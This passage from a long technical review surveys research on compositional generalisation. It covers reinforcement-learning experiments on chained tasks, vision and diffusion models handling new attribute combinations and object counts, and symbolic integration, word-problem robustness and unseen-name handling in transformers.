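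Park and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that the structure of a problem, not its length, is the main source of difficulty. The 3-billion-weight model's average accuracy fell by 42 percentage points when the puzzles went from four numbers to five, while its scores for the three shapes in the table differ by only nine points. But larger puzzles also have deeper trees, so structure may account for some of the fall.

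### New chains of string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions. The researchers used 25 functions on strings, such as removing the vowels or reversing the order of the letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned every function separately. In the second stage, the model saw only the names, and the researchers compared three kinds of practice. They tested the model on chains of functions that the second stage had left out.

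| Second stage of training | Chains of two functions | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function chains | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function chains | 64% | 27% |

Practice on two-function chains also raised accuracy on four-function chains from 1% to about 15%. The improvement required both composed problems and reinforcement learning.

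On chains of five functions, a model trained on a mixture of one and two functions was 4 percentage points ahead of the starting model with one attempt per problem, and about 25 points ahead with 1,024 attempts. The trained model could therefore solve problems that the starting model practically never solved, rather than only choosing better among answers it could already give.

The skill also carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning on string functions alone, and 35% after it. The same training did not help a model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics.

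The model's mistakes suggest that reinforcement learning might have removed a habit rather than created a new ability. Before the second stage, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its responses to three-function chains, for instance by applying only one function. The first stage had trained it only on single functions, so it may have picked up a habit of applying just one, much as other models learned to write a fixed number of steps.

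Longer chains remained difficult too. If errors were independent, a score of 64% on two functions would mean 80% accuracy per function and about 51% on three functions, but the actual score on three was 27%. Some of the functions repeat or double the string, so later functions often have more text to process.

### Separate skills that stay separate

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got weaker results with mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate problems for each skill in a pair, then tested it on problems that needed both skills. After training, accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%. In one pair, accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems usually improved little or not at all.

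One pair consisted of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial, which are the values of x that make it zero. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so comparing real roots would suggest that the polynomials have no common factor. A solver has to factorise them or adapt the method for whole numbers. Sun and colleagues chose problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill after the other, which makes these problems a harder test than a chain of functions.

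*OMEGA* is therefore weak evidence that models cannot chain skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models did combine programming skills after reinforcement learning. It suggests that the results differ because the programming tasks join modules together, whereas the mathematics problems require new reasoning steps. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the difference to *OMEGA*'s training, which never rewarded combining skills. Their own model also failed to combine functions after being trained on them one at a time.

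### Practising the whole task

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice directly. Their tasks involve operations on stored data. A single-skill problem might ask for the result of inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem continues with further operations:

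| Operation | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insert 4 at position 2 | [1, 2, 4, 3] |
| Delete position 0 | [2, 4, 3] |
| Insert 5 at position 1 | [2, 5, 4, 3] |

One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations and another on composed problems, for the same number of steps. Both received a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

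Training on single operations often improved the model's performance on them but helped little with composed problems. Training on composed problems improved performance on those considerably, and the model did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry when insertions and deletions alternated.

The second copy may have had more practice per training step, because a composed problem contains several operations. Extra practice cannot explain the results on the hardest task, in which the model had to work on separate branches and then merge them. Every model was nearly perfect at that task's single operations, but the one that had practised only those soon fell to almost zero accuracy on composed problems as they got longer. Even the model that had practised composed problems became much less accurate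 at greater lengths.

He and colleagues give two reasons for the asymmetry. First, errors accumulate over a sequence of operations. Second, each operation leaves the data in a state that may be rare or absent in single-operation training. This is a coverage problem, like the one that arises when functions appear in unfamiliar places.

### Why the findings disagree

Training on composed problems during reinforcement learning is not always enough. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, where totals return to 0 after 10, with random symbols standing for the numbers. In a composed problem, each part uses the answer to the previous one. For example, if an unknown number times 5 equals 5, that number is 1. If a second unknown plus that 1 equals 1, the second unknown is 0.

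The model first learned from worked solutions, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy on longer problems rose substantially if the worked solutions included two-part problems, but did not improve if they covered only single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the results on string functions.

| Study | Starting model | Composed problems in training | Improvement on combinations |
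|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion weights | Three and four numbers | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two functions | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | Usually little |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two others | None | Little |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two others | Sequences of operations | Yes |
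| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Two parts in worked solutions, then three to five | Yes |

The choice of starting model cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the same models succeed with some training data and fail with other data. Differences in reward are also unlikely to explain it, because Yuan et al., He et al. and Krishnamurthy et al. all rewarded correct final answers, and the Countdown study added only a small bonus for formatting. The studies differ most clearly in whether training included composed problems.

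Training on three to five parts may have failed because the model made too few correct attempts to reward. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with chains of two functions, which their model could sometimes solve. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They found that a short period of supervised training on composed examples, with answers assembled from the model's own solutions to the parts, can get reinforcement learning started, particularly when the model's own attempts rarely succeed.

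Lucky guesses may also have interfered in the arithmetic task. Each answer is one of 11 symbols, so at least one of eight random guesses would be right 53% of the time, and the reward could then reinforce faulty reasoning. A lucky guess is much less likely when the answer is a transformed string.

A shortage of correct attempts cannot be the whole explanation, though. The smallest Countdown model solved almost no four-number puzzles before training, yet all three runs trained only on those puzzles succeeded. Even very rare successes may be enough when there are hundreds of thousands of puzzles to practise on, whereas the arithmetic experiments used 1,024 problems.

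Two workshop papers disagree, which leaves the broader dispute open. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer that first learned chains of simple symbol replacements. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved certain problems even when given many more attempts, but it solved them afterwards. Ma and Anand (2026) studied program writing in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their experiments, supervised examples taught the models to combine functions, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability without extending it to deeper combinations.

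### From two-part to three-part problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied composed training to ordinary mathematics problems. They linked two existing problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. Suppose the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1. In the combined problem, X stands for the first answer, and Y, defined as 6 less than X, replaces the 1. A program only has to check the final answer.

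They trained four Qwen3 models on either the original problems or two-part combinations, and then tested them on three-part combinations.

| Model | Trained on original problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion, only some active at a time | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models trained on single problems already solved many three-part problems, unlike the model trained on single string functions. Pretraining and the single problems, which each take several steps, had probably taught them a lot about using the result of one step in the next.

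The gains could come entirely from higher accuracy on each part, without the model learning anything new about combining them. If the parts succeed independently, a 40.3% success rate on three parts corresponds to 74% on each part, and 69.4% corresponds to 89%.

In a control experiment on the smallest model, linking the problems in each pair improved the average score on ordinary tests of mathematics and science. With about 12,000 training problems in each case, the model averaged 30.3% after training on linked pairs, 28.1% after training on the original problems, and 24.8% after training on the same pairs without a link.

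Linking problems also makes easy ones useful for training again. When trained on the original problems, the smallest model eventually solved about 75% of them on every attempt, so it could learn nothing more from those problems.

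## Images with new attribute combinations or more objects

Researchers can run similar tests on images. A recognition network has to name the colour and shape of an object when that combination never appeared in training, and a generator has to draw it. An image with more objects than any training image corresponds to a longer sequence.

### Withholding pairs of attributes

Uselis and colleagues used pairs of attributes with n values each and trained networks on k combinations per value. The table shows an example with three digits, three colours and two combinations per value.

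| Digit | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training | Training | Test |
| 3 | Test | Training | Training |
| 6 | Training | Test | Training |

The main network was a ResNet-50, a standard design for image recognition, with a separate output for each attribute. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the network recognised almost everything in those combinations. On the withheld combinations, digit recognition fell by about 78 percentage points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A network that used colour as a clue to the digit would score this badly, because in training the colour of each test image had appeared only with the other two digits.

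Adding more images of the same combinations hardly helped. Accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 points lower even with four times as many images. But in this experiment each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, a network can predict both attributes from either one, and more images of red circles cannot correct this. A test on photographs of real objects is better evidence because each value appeared in two combinations. Extra images still did not help.

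Increasing the number of values helped, even when the number of combinations per value stayed the same and the network therefore saw a smaller share of the grid. Training on a larger share of the grid also helped. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 images, accuracy on new combinations was 66.0% after training on 40% of the combinations and 95.1% after training on 80%. These scores are optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose which version of each network to keep.

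When training covered less than 10% of the combinations, the networks' internal representations did not capture even the separate attributes well. At moderate coverage, a simple classifier trained on every combination could read both attributes from the representation, but the network itself got only 60% to 80% of new combinations right. Above about 75% coverage, accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets, and the representations were close to sums.

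### One vector for each attribute

A representation is linearly factored if it is the sum of one vector per attribute. The table shows an example, with the vector for each colour and shape in brackets.

| | Circle (0, 1) | Square (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Red (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Blue (5, 0) | (5, 1) | (5, 4) |

The representations of the other three combinations determine that of a blue square. Adding the vectors for a blue circle and a red square, then subtracting the vector for a red circle, gives (5, 1) + (2, 4) − (2, 1) = (5, 4).

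With 10 colours and 10 shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations out of 100 determine every sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. One suitable choice is a red object of every shape and a circle of every other colour. Nineteen combinations are enough, even though there are 20 vectors, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged.

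The training combinations must link every colour and shape, directly or through others, just as Redhardt and colleagues' training tasks had to link all the modules. If the colours and shapes fall into separate groups, the training combinations don't determine the sums for a colour from one group paired with a shape from another.

Uselis and colleagues' theorem uses 20 combinations, with each colour and each shape appearing twice. The combinations form a cycle: colour 1 with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on until colour 10 with shapes 10 and 1. The researchers assume that the representations are exact sums and that the 20 vectors together span 19 dimensions, which roughly means that a change of colour cannot look like a change of shape. A linear classifier can then learn to recognise the other 80 combinations perfectly. The proof wrongly treats the 20 equations as independent,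 when any one of them follows from the other 19, but this does not affect the result.

The theorem assumes a network that already represents images as sums, so it doesn't mean that a network can learn from 20 combinations. In the experiments, networks developed such representations only after training on most of the grid. The theorem is more relevant to pretrained networks, which may already have them.

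### CLIP and DINO

CLIP learned to match images with captions, while the DINO models learned from images without labels. Uselis and colleagues left these models unchanged and trained small classifiers on their representations. The table shows accuracy on new combinations of 14 colours and 14 abstract shapes. The researchers invented the shapes, so the models had probably not seen these combinations in pretraining.

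| Pretrained model | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINOv1 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

Across the datasets, pretrained models did better than a network trained from scratch, but they still needed to see many of the combinations. In a separate test based on the theorem, with two combinations per value, the best model recognised at least one attribute in each dataset with over 90% accuracy. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No model was perfect on both attributes, so their representations are only partly additive.

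Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, found that sums of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the representations of CLIP, DINO and similar models. Models with higher values recognised new combinations more accurately. The paper also proves that, for attributes with two values each, a linear classifier can meet two strict conditions only if the representations are sums and changes in different attributes are at right angles to each other. The classifier must generalise perfectly from every permitted training set, and its confidence in each answer must be the same whichever set it learned from. A model could fail the second condition and still recognise most new combinations, so the proof does not show that sums are necessary for good performance in practice.

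### Drawing new pairs

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. At each step, a network calculates how to change every pixel. The network receives a condition, such as a caption or a list of attributes, that specifies what to draw.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models to draw shapes in given colours. When the total number of images was fixed, training on more colour–shape pairs improved accuracy on new pairs, but training on more images of each pair did not. With about 15,000 images, accuracy on new pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared with at least six.

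New combinations are harder to draw when they involve several objects. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) withheld some combinations from training for three kinds of scene, and performance fell as they withheld more. Models were best at recombining the colours of a sphere and a cube, worse at recombining a colour with a number of objects, and worst at recombining a colour with the direction from one object to another.

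### Drawing more objects than in training

In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested whether diffusion models can draw more objects than their training images contained. The images came from CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple solid objects. Bradley trained models on images with one object, one to three objects, or one to five objects, using 500,000 images for each number of objects, and then asked the models to draw objects at up to 12 locations.

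Three models differed only in how they received the object locations. The first received a 16 × 16 grid that marked every object in the image. The second received the same kind of grid with only one randomly chosen object marked. The third received a list with ten slots for coordinates, filled in random order.

A model succeeds at K locations if at least half of its images contain K objects and at least 90% contain K − 2 or more. Bradley calls this definition intentionally generous. The table gives the largest K up to which each model always succeeded. The last two rows show modified networks that process the image in small patches.

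| How the model received locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, patches | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of coordinates, patches | Not tested | 9 | Not tested |

The format of the condition determined whether a model could draw seven objects or only three, much as the format of a sum affects how far addition generalises. The training data also had to include images with different numbers of objects. After training on single objects, the unmodified grid models always drew one object, whatever the condition.

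### Why local dependence helps

Bradley's explanation is that the successful model treats each part of the image separately. Suppose an image consists of a background and separate regions, and each region depends only on its own location mark. The probability of the whole image is then a product:

p(image | marks) = p × p(region 1 | mark 1) × p(region 2 | mark 2) × …

A diffusion model must estimate how the logarithm of this probability changes when a pixel changes. The logarithm turns the product into a sum in which each pixel appears in only one term, so the correct change to a pixel depends only on the other pixels in its region and on that region's mark. Bradley calls this a local conditional score and proves that a model has scores of this form exactly when its image distribution is such a product. A model with these scores processes an image with seven objects as a collection of regions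 like those in its training images.

CLEVR images are only approximately products, because objects can hide each other or cast shadows on each other. Bradley proves that the approximation improves as noise is added, so the model could place the objects in the early, noisy steps and fill in the details later.

Measurements support this explanation. Bradley removed one location at a time from the conditioning input and recorded how the model's output changed at different pixels. In the model that drew seven objects, the output at each location depended mainly on that location's own mark during the noisiest steps. In the two models that failed, the output at a location either did not depend on any mark or depended on distant ones.

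Each modified network updates a small cell of the image using only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it and the locations within that block. With the same training images and the same kind of condition, this raised the limit from two objects to nine for the grid with one mark. The model failed again when Bradley enlarged the block to cover the whole image, so the improvement came from the restriction to nearby cells, not the change to patches. The list model also improved, from three objects to nine, although it often put objects in the wrong places.

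This solution builds in a fact about the task, as place-value labels do for addition. It suits conditions that name a location, but a phrase such as "in watercolour" affects every pixel. Bradley also examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model, with a prompt that asked for a dog, a horse and a cat side by side, in that order from left to right. Each word had almost the same influence at different places in the image, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places. Bradley found some signs that SDXL separates ideas such as animals and art styles internally, but the separation was only slightly clearer than in the finished images.

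### Counts without locations

People who use image generators usually ask for a number of objects without saying where each should go. Jeong and colleagues point out that this makes Bradley's setting hard to compare with ordinary use. Sethi and colleagues tested a model that received only a number. They trained it on images of two to seven circles, then asked for zero, one, eight or nine. The model always drew the right number within the training range, but did so in only 52.5% of images outside it. The result varied greatly between the three seeds, and one run failed at every new number except zero. A different network design of about the same size averaged 79.6%.

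Large text-to-image systems also have trouble with counting. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems and methods, including five commercial ones, on requests for up to 100 objects. Performance fell sharply as the number of objects rose, and all nine were weak above 50. Their training data are mostly unknown, so the drop may reflect the difficulty of large numbers rather than a failure to generalise beyond the training data.

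### What counts as a failure

A recognition test has one correct answer for each attribute, so a program can mark it. The main choice is how to combine the scores for each attribute. Uselis and colleagues averaged them, so a network that always got the colour right and the shape wrong would score 50%. It would score zero if both had to be right.

Many images can satisfy the same request, so evaluating generation requires deciding which errors matter. Bradley's rule accepts images with too many objects. At nine locations, the patch-based grid model trained on up to three objects drew exactly nine objects in 34% of images and ten in 31%. At two of the reported limits, the models fell short even under this lenient rule. The list model trained on up to five objects drew six or more in only 40% of images when asked for six, and the patch-based list model drew nine or more in 43% when asked for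 nine. The main success doesn't depend on the rule's leniency, because the model with every object marked drew exactly seven objects in 79% of images.

An image can also contain the right number of objects but have them in the wrong places. Bradley's automatic counter included objects in places that weren't requested, so it may overstate the performance of the model that learned from one mark per image. A generator can also get a familiar attribute wrong when another attribute is unfamiliar. In one model from Sethi and colleagues, requesting an unfamiliar position reduced accuracy on familiar shapes from 100% to 32%.

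The program used to check the images can also make mistakes. When Sethi and colleagues tested new combinations of shape and number, most images contained touching objects, which their program counted as one. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested three automatic counters on artificial grids with a known number of objects. On one set of grids with 30 objects, the best counter was exactly right 83% of the time and the worst 40%. A generator that always drew 30 objects would therefore appear to fail on many images.

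## Symbolic mathematics and logic with unfamiliar expressions and names

A rule of algebra or logic applies whatever numbers and letters appear in it. The integral of k cos(mx) is (k/m) sin(mx) for every nonzero m, and a valid argument stays valid if every A is replaced with Q. "Symbolic generalisation" can refer to generalisation across at least four kinds of change, and a network may handle one but not another.

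| Change | Example from training | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger constants | 3 cos(5x) | 340 cos(771x) |
| Deeper expressions | At most 15 operations | 35 operations |
| New combinations of operations | x² and cos x separately | x² + cos x |
| New names | If A then B | If Q then R |

### Integrals that differ slightly from solved ones

Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the original one. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained six-layer transformers from scratch to do this. They generated some problems forwards, by using a conventional algebra program to integrate random functions, and others backwards, by differentiating random functions and using the derivatives as the problems. They also derived new integrals from known ones through integration by parts.

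On new problems from the same generators, the network's first answer was right 94% to 98% of the time. On 500 backward problems it scored 98.4%, while the algebra program Mathematica scored 84.0% with a 30-second limit. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) objects that this comparison counts timeouts and wrong answers as the same failure. Timeouts caused only about a fifth of Mathematica's failures, so they cannot explain the gap, but the distinction still matters because most users would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

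Accuracy fell sharply when the test problems came from a different generator. In the table, a problem counts as solved if any of 50 candidate answers was right.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Backward integration problems average 70 tokens and their answers 21, while forward problems average 19 tokens and their answers 50. According to Lample and Charton, a network trained on backward problems learns that integration shortens expressions, which is false for forward problems.

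*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the version trained on all three kinds of problem. It failed on problems very similar to ones it could solve.

| Problem | Correct integral | Network's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cos(39x) | (10/13) sin(39x) | Correct |
| 17 cos(83x) | (17/83) sin(83x) | (1/17) sin(83x) |
| 26x⁴² | (26/43)x⁴³ | Correct |
| 88x⁴² | (88/43)x⁴³ | 8x⁴³ |
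| x²⁰⁹ | x²¹⁰/210 | Correct |
| x⁷⁶⁴ | x⁷⁶⁵/765 | Correct |
| x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ | x²¹⁰/210 + x⁷⁶⁵/765 | x²⁰⁵/205 |

With constants of at most 100, which the training data covered, the network's first answer was wrong for 28% of integration problems of the form k cos(mx) and 46% of those of the form kx⁴². In a sample of the training data, 99.4% of positive whole numbers were between 1 and 100. The network made no mistakes on k ln(mx), whose integral, kx(ln(mx) − 1), only requires copying the constants into a fixed pattern, while the other two integrals require a division. With much larger constants, the failure rate on some simple functions approached 100%.

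To test new combinations, Welleck and colleagues added problems that the network had solved separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a network that applied this rule would make no mistakes. The network failed on 15% of sums of two problems and 79% of sums of four, although the sums were no longer than training problems. It failed on 85% of sums of two powers of x, such as those in the table. The exponents in that test went up to 1,000, so it combined unfamiliar sums with rare numbers.

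Accuracy declined more gradually as expressions got deeper. The network was trained on problems with up to 15 operations. It failed on 1.6% of problems in that range, 17% of those with 25 operations and 59% of those with 35.

The network made errors even when integrating constants. For −33, it wrote x² + x − (x + 16)², which simplifies to −31x − 256, instead of the correct −33x. Checking more candidate answers helped on simple functions, but with 50 candidates the network still failed on 71% of sums of two powers.

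### The same tests on language models

These failures come from one small network from 2019. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, ran a similar test on large language models. They turned 100 university-level problems on integrals, limits, series and differential equations into 35,368 problems by adding letters, replacing the letters with numbers of up to ten digits, or inserting complicated expressions equal to 1. For instance, multiplying part of a problem by sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax) doesn't change the answer.

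The average success rate was 74.6% on the original problems and 46.8% on the whole set. Nearly half the set consists of problems with several inserted expressions, so the second figure mostly reflects deeper expressions. The models could simplify each inserted expression by itself, which suggests the size of the whole problem caused the difficulty. Models often did worse with numbers than with letters, even though a model that can solve the letter version could substitute the numbers afterwards. The strongest models lost much less accuracy than the others. Running code helped weaker models but made no difference to advanced ones.

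Some systems use a network to choose between valid methods instead of having it produce the integral itself, so a poor choice slows the computation but does not make the answer wrong. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) found few studies that replace an algebra program with a network.

### Altered word problems

School word problems allow a similar test in ordinary language. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, even though the new numbers were about as large as the old ones. Adding relevant clauses lowered accuracy further, and adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer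 lowered it by up to 65%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns rather than reason formally. Part of their evidence is the spread in accuracy between versions, which exceeded 12 percentage points for one model. This spread is weak evidence, because a model with an 85% chance of answering each question correctly would, by luck alone, show a gap of about 16 points between its best and worst results on 50 sets of 100 questions. The consistent drop in accuracy from the original questions is better evidence, although it could also mean that some originals were in the training data. For GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

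Newer models cope much better with this kind of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on altered versions of the same 100 questions. The stronger models mostly withstood rewording, typing errors and new formatting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context well. All four failed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and they tended to calculate an answer even when a question rested on an impossible premise. This last failure is one of recognising a faulty question rather than of applying a familiar method to new symbols.

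Results on harder problems are mixed. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* reports examples in which rewriting olympiad problems lowered the accuracy of frontier models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of competition problems in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Golsefid notes that these changes include ciphers and reversed text, so a model has to decode the problem before solving it. A large drop is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on particular names or numbers.

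Having a model write code does not reliably solve this problem. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model that wrote programs was less robust to new names and numbers than one that reasoned in words. Running a program exactly as written does not correct a model's misreading of the question.

### A logic problem whose names cannot matter

Names have no effect at all on the answer to a problem such as this:

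| | With familiar names | With new names |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | If B then A. If A and B then C. | If R then Q. If Q and R then S. |
| Fact | B | R |
| Question | Is C true? | Is S true? |
| Reasoning | B gives A, and A and B give C | R gives Q, and Q and R give S |
| Answer | Yes | Yes |

Writing out reasoning with unfamiliar names is harder for a network than answering yes or no, because it must produce the new names as well as recognise the pattern. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, analysed the easier case, using tasks such as deciding whether two symbols are the same. They proved that a simplified transformer, in which only the last layer learns, classifies strings of new symbols correctly if training examples do not share names in misleading ways. A large vocabulary makes such overlaps rarer on average, but the number of names is not a complete measure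 of coverage, because two training sets with equally frequent names can still differ in which examples overlap.

### Why unseen names become indistinguishable

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in *To See the Unseen*. A transformer has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. It predicts the next token by computing another vector and giving the highest probability to the tokens whose output vectors match it best. Many models, including those in this study, also use the output vectors to represent input tokens.

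If a token never occurs as an answer in training, each step lowers its probability by pushing its output vector away from the vectors the network computes. All unseen tokens receive almost the same push. Suppose the vectors of two unseen tokens start at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training adds (−5, −5) to both. They end at (−4, −5) and (−5, −4), which point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The network then has little basis for telling the two tokens apart.

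Lazić and colleagues proved that the vectors can also move closer together. In one step of ordinary gradient descent, the distance between two unseen tokens' vectors is multiplied by at most

1 − η(λ − r²p),

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, r is the greatest length of the network's computed vector and p is the highest probability it still gives either token. The distance shrinks once r²p is less than λ. In experiments with a more common training method, unseen tokens' vectors became alike even without the penalty, so this proof cannot be the whole explanation. The shared push may account for the rest.

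### Making new names usable

The experiments used ten-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million weights, trained from scratch on logic problems with written reasoning. The training problems used 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 names, and the researchers reserved another 100 tokens for testing. Every network did well with familiar names, but the standard network failed when even one name was new, because it had learned never to write that token. It usually left the new name out or wrote a familiar one instead, so it answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

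The remedy has three parts. An extra attention mechanism copies the vectors of input tokens directly towards the output, which makes it easier to write an unseen name. Training on many names makes the network rely less on particular ones. Fixing all token vectors at their random starting values, or resetting them every 100 steps, prevents the collapse.

With a copying mechanism and 9,600 training names, the networks could handle problems in which only the name in the question was new, but not problems in which every name was new. Networks with fixed vectors could handle both, and adding the copying mechanism either raised their accuracy or reduced the number of training names they needed. Regular resetting also worked if there were enough training names or a copying mechanism.

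One result suggests that collapse does not always prevent generalisation. When resetting stopped after 10,000 steps, the unseen vectors became alike again, with a similarity of about 0.9. Networks with the copying mechanism still generalised unless they had trained on the smallest set of names. Lazić and colleagues suggest that the networks' attention was sharp enough to pick up the small remaining differences.

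Fixed vectors are a poor choice for a general language model, because they made small models considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Larger models do show some evidence of collapse, though. Gemma 3 has 99 tokens that its developers left unused. Their average similarity was 0.78 in the version with 1 billion weights, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the version with 27 billion, compared with 0.01. The smallest version needed about 5,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach 90% accuracy on logic problems when the names were unused tokens, and under 500 when they were letters or adjectives. The unused tokens also lacked any useful pretraining, so collapse may not be the only reason for the delay.

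Most new names in real use consist of several familiar tokens, which avoids the collapse but makes name length a problem. Small networks handled new names of familiar lengths but did worse when a name was even one token longer than any in training. Networks trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to truncate longer ones.

### Networks built to ignore names

A designer can also make it impossible for names to affect the answer. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, process a separate copy of the input for each name. Each copy marks one name as "this" and all the others as "other":

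| Copy | Rule | Fact | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | If this then other | This | Other? |
| For B | If other then this | Other | This? |

The same weights process every copy, and attention lets the copies share information. Renaming A and B only changes which copy belongs to which name, so the names in the answer must change in the same way. Adding a new name requires another copy but no new weights.

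In one task, a network had to find true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that would make the formula true. The training data in this comparison always introduced variable names in the same order, so a network could wrongly rely on that order. The consistency score ranges from 0%, when all renamed versions of a problem get different answers, to 100%, when they all get equivalent answers.

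| Network | Correct answers | Consistency with five names |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.6% | 10.7% |
| Standard, with renaming in training | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Random vectors for names | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Built to ignore names | 98.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, without this training | 99.7% | 1.0% |

Changing the names in the training examples gave most of the improvement in accuracy and required no new architecture. GPT-5.2's score shows that a model can give inconsistent answers that are still correct, because a formula can have many solutions and GPT-5.2 found different correct ones when the names changed.

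Işık and Li also trained their network on formulas with at most five names and tested it on formulas with up to ten. It solved 95.1% of these, and GPT-5.2 solved 99.5% of a smaller sample. On formulas about events over time, their network solved 90.5% and GPT-5.2 solved 81.5%. The method needs a lot of computation when there are hundreds of names, and it cannot introduce a name that is absent from the input, which programmers and mathematicians often need to do.

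### Withholding part of a rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, withheld part of a rule from training instead of only changing names. The rule describes a cellular automaton, here a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld one by giving the network no correction during training at any cell with that pattern.

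Suppose the withheld pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The other patterns point the wrong way:

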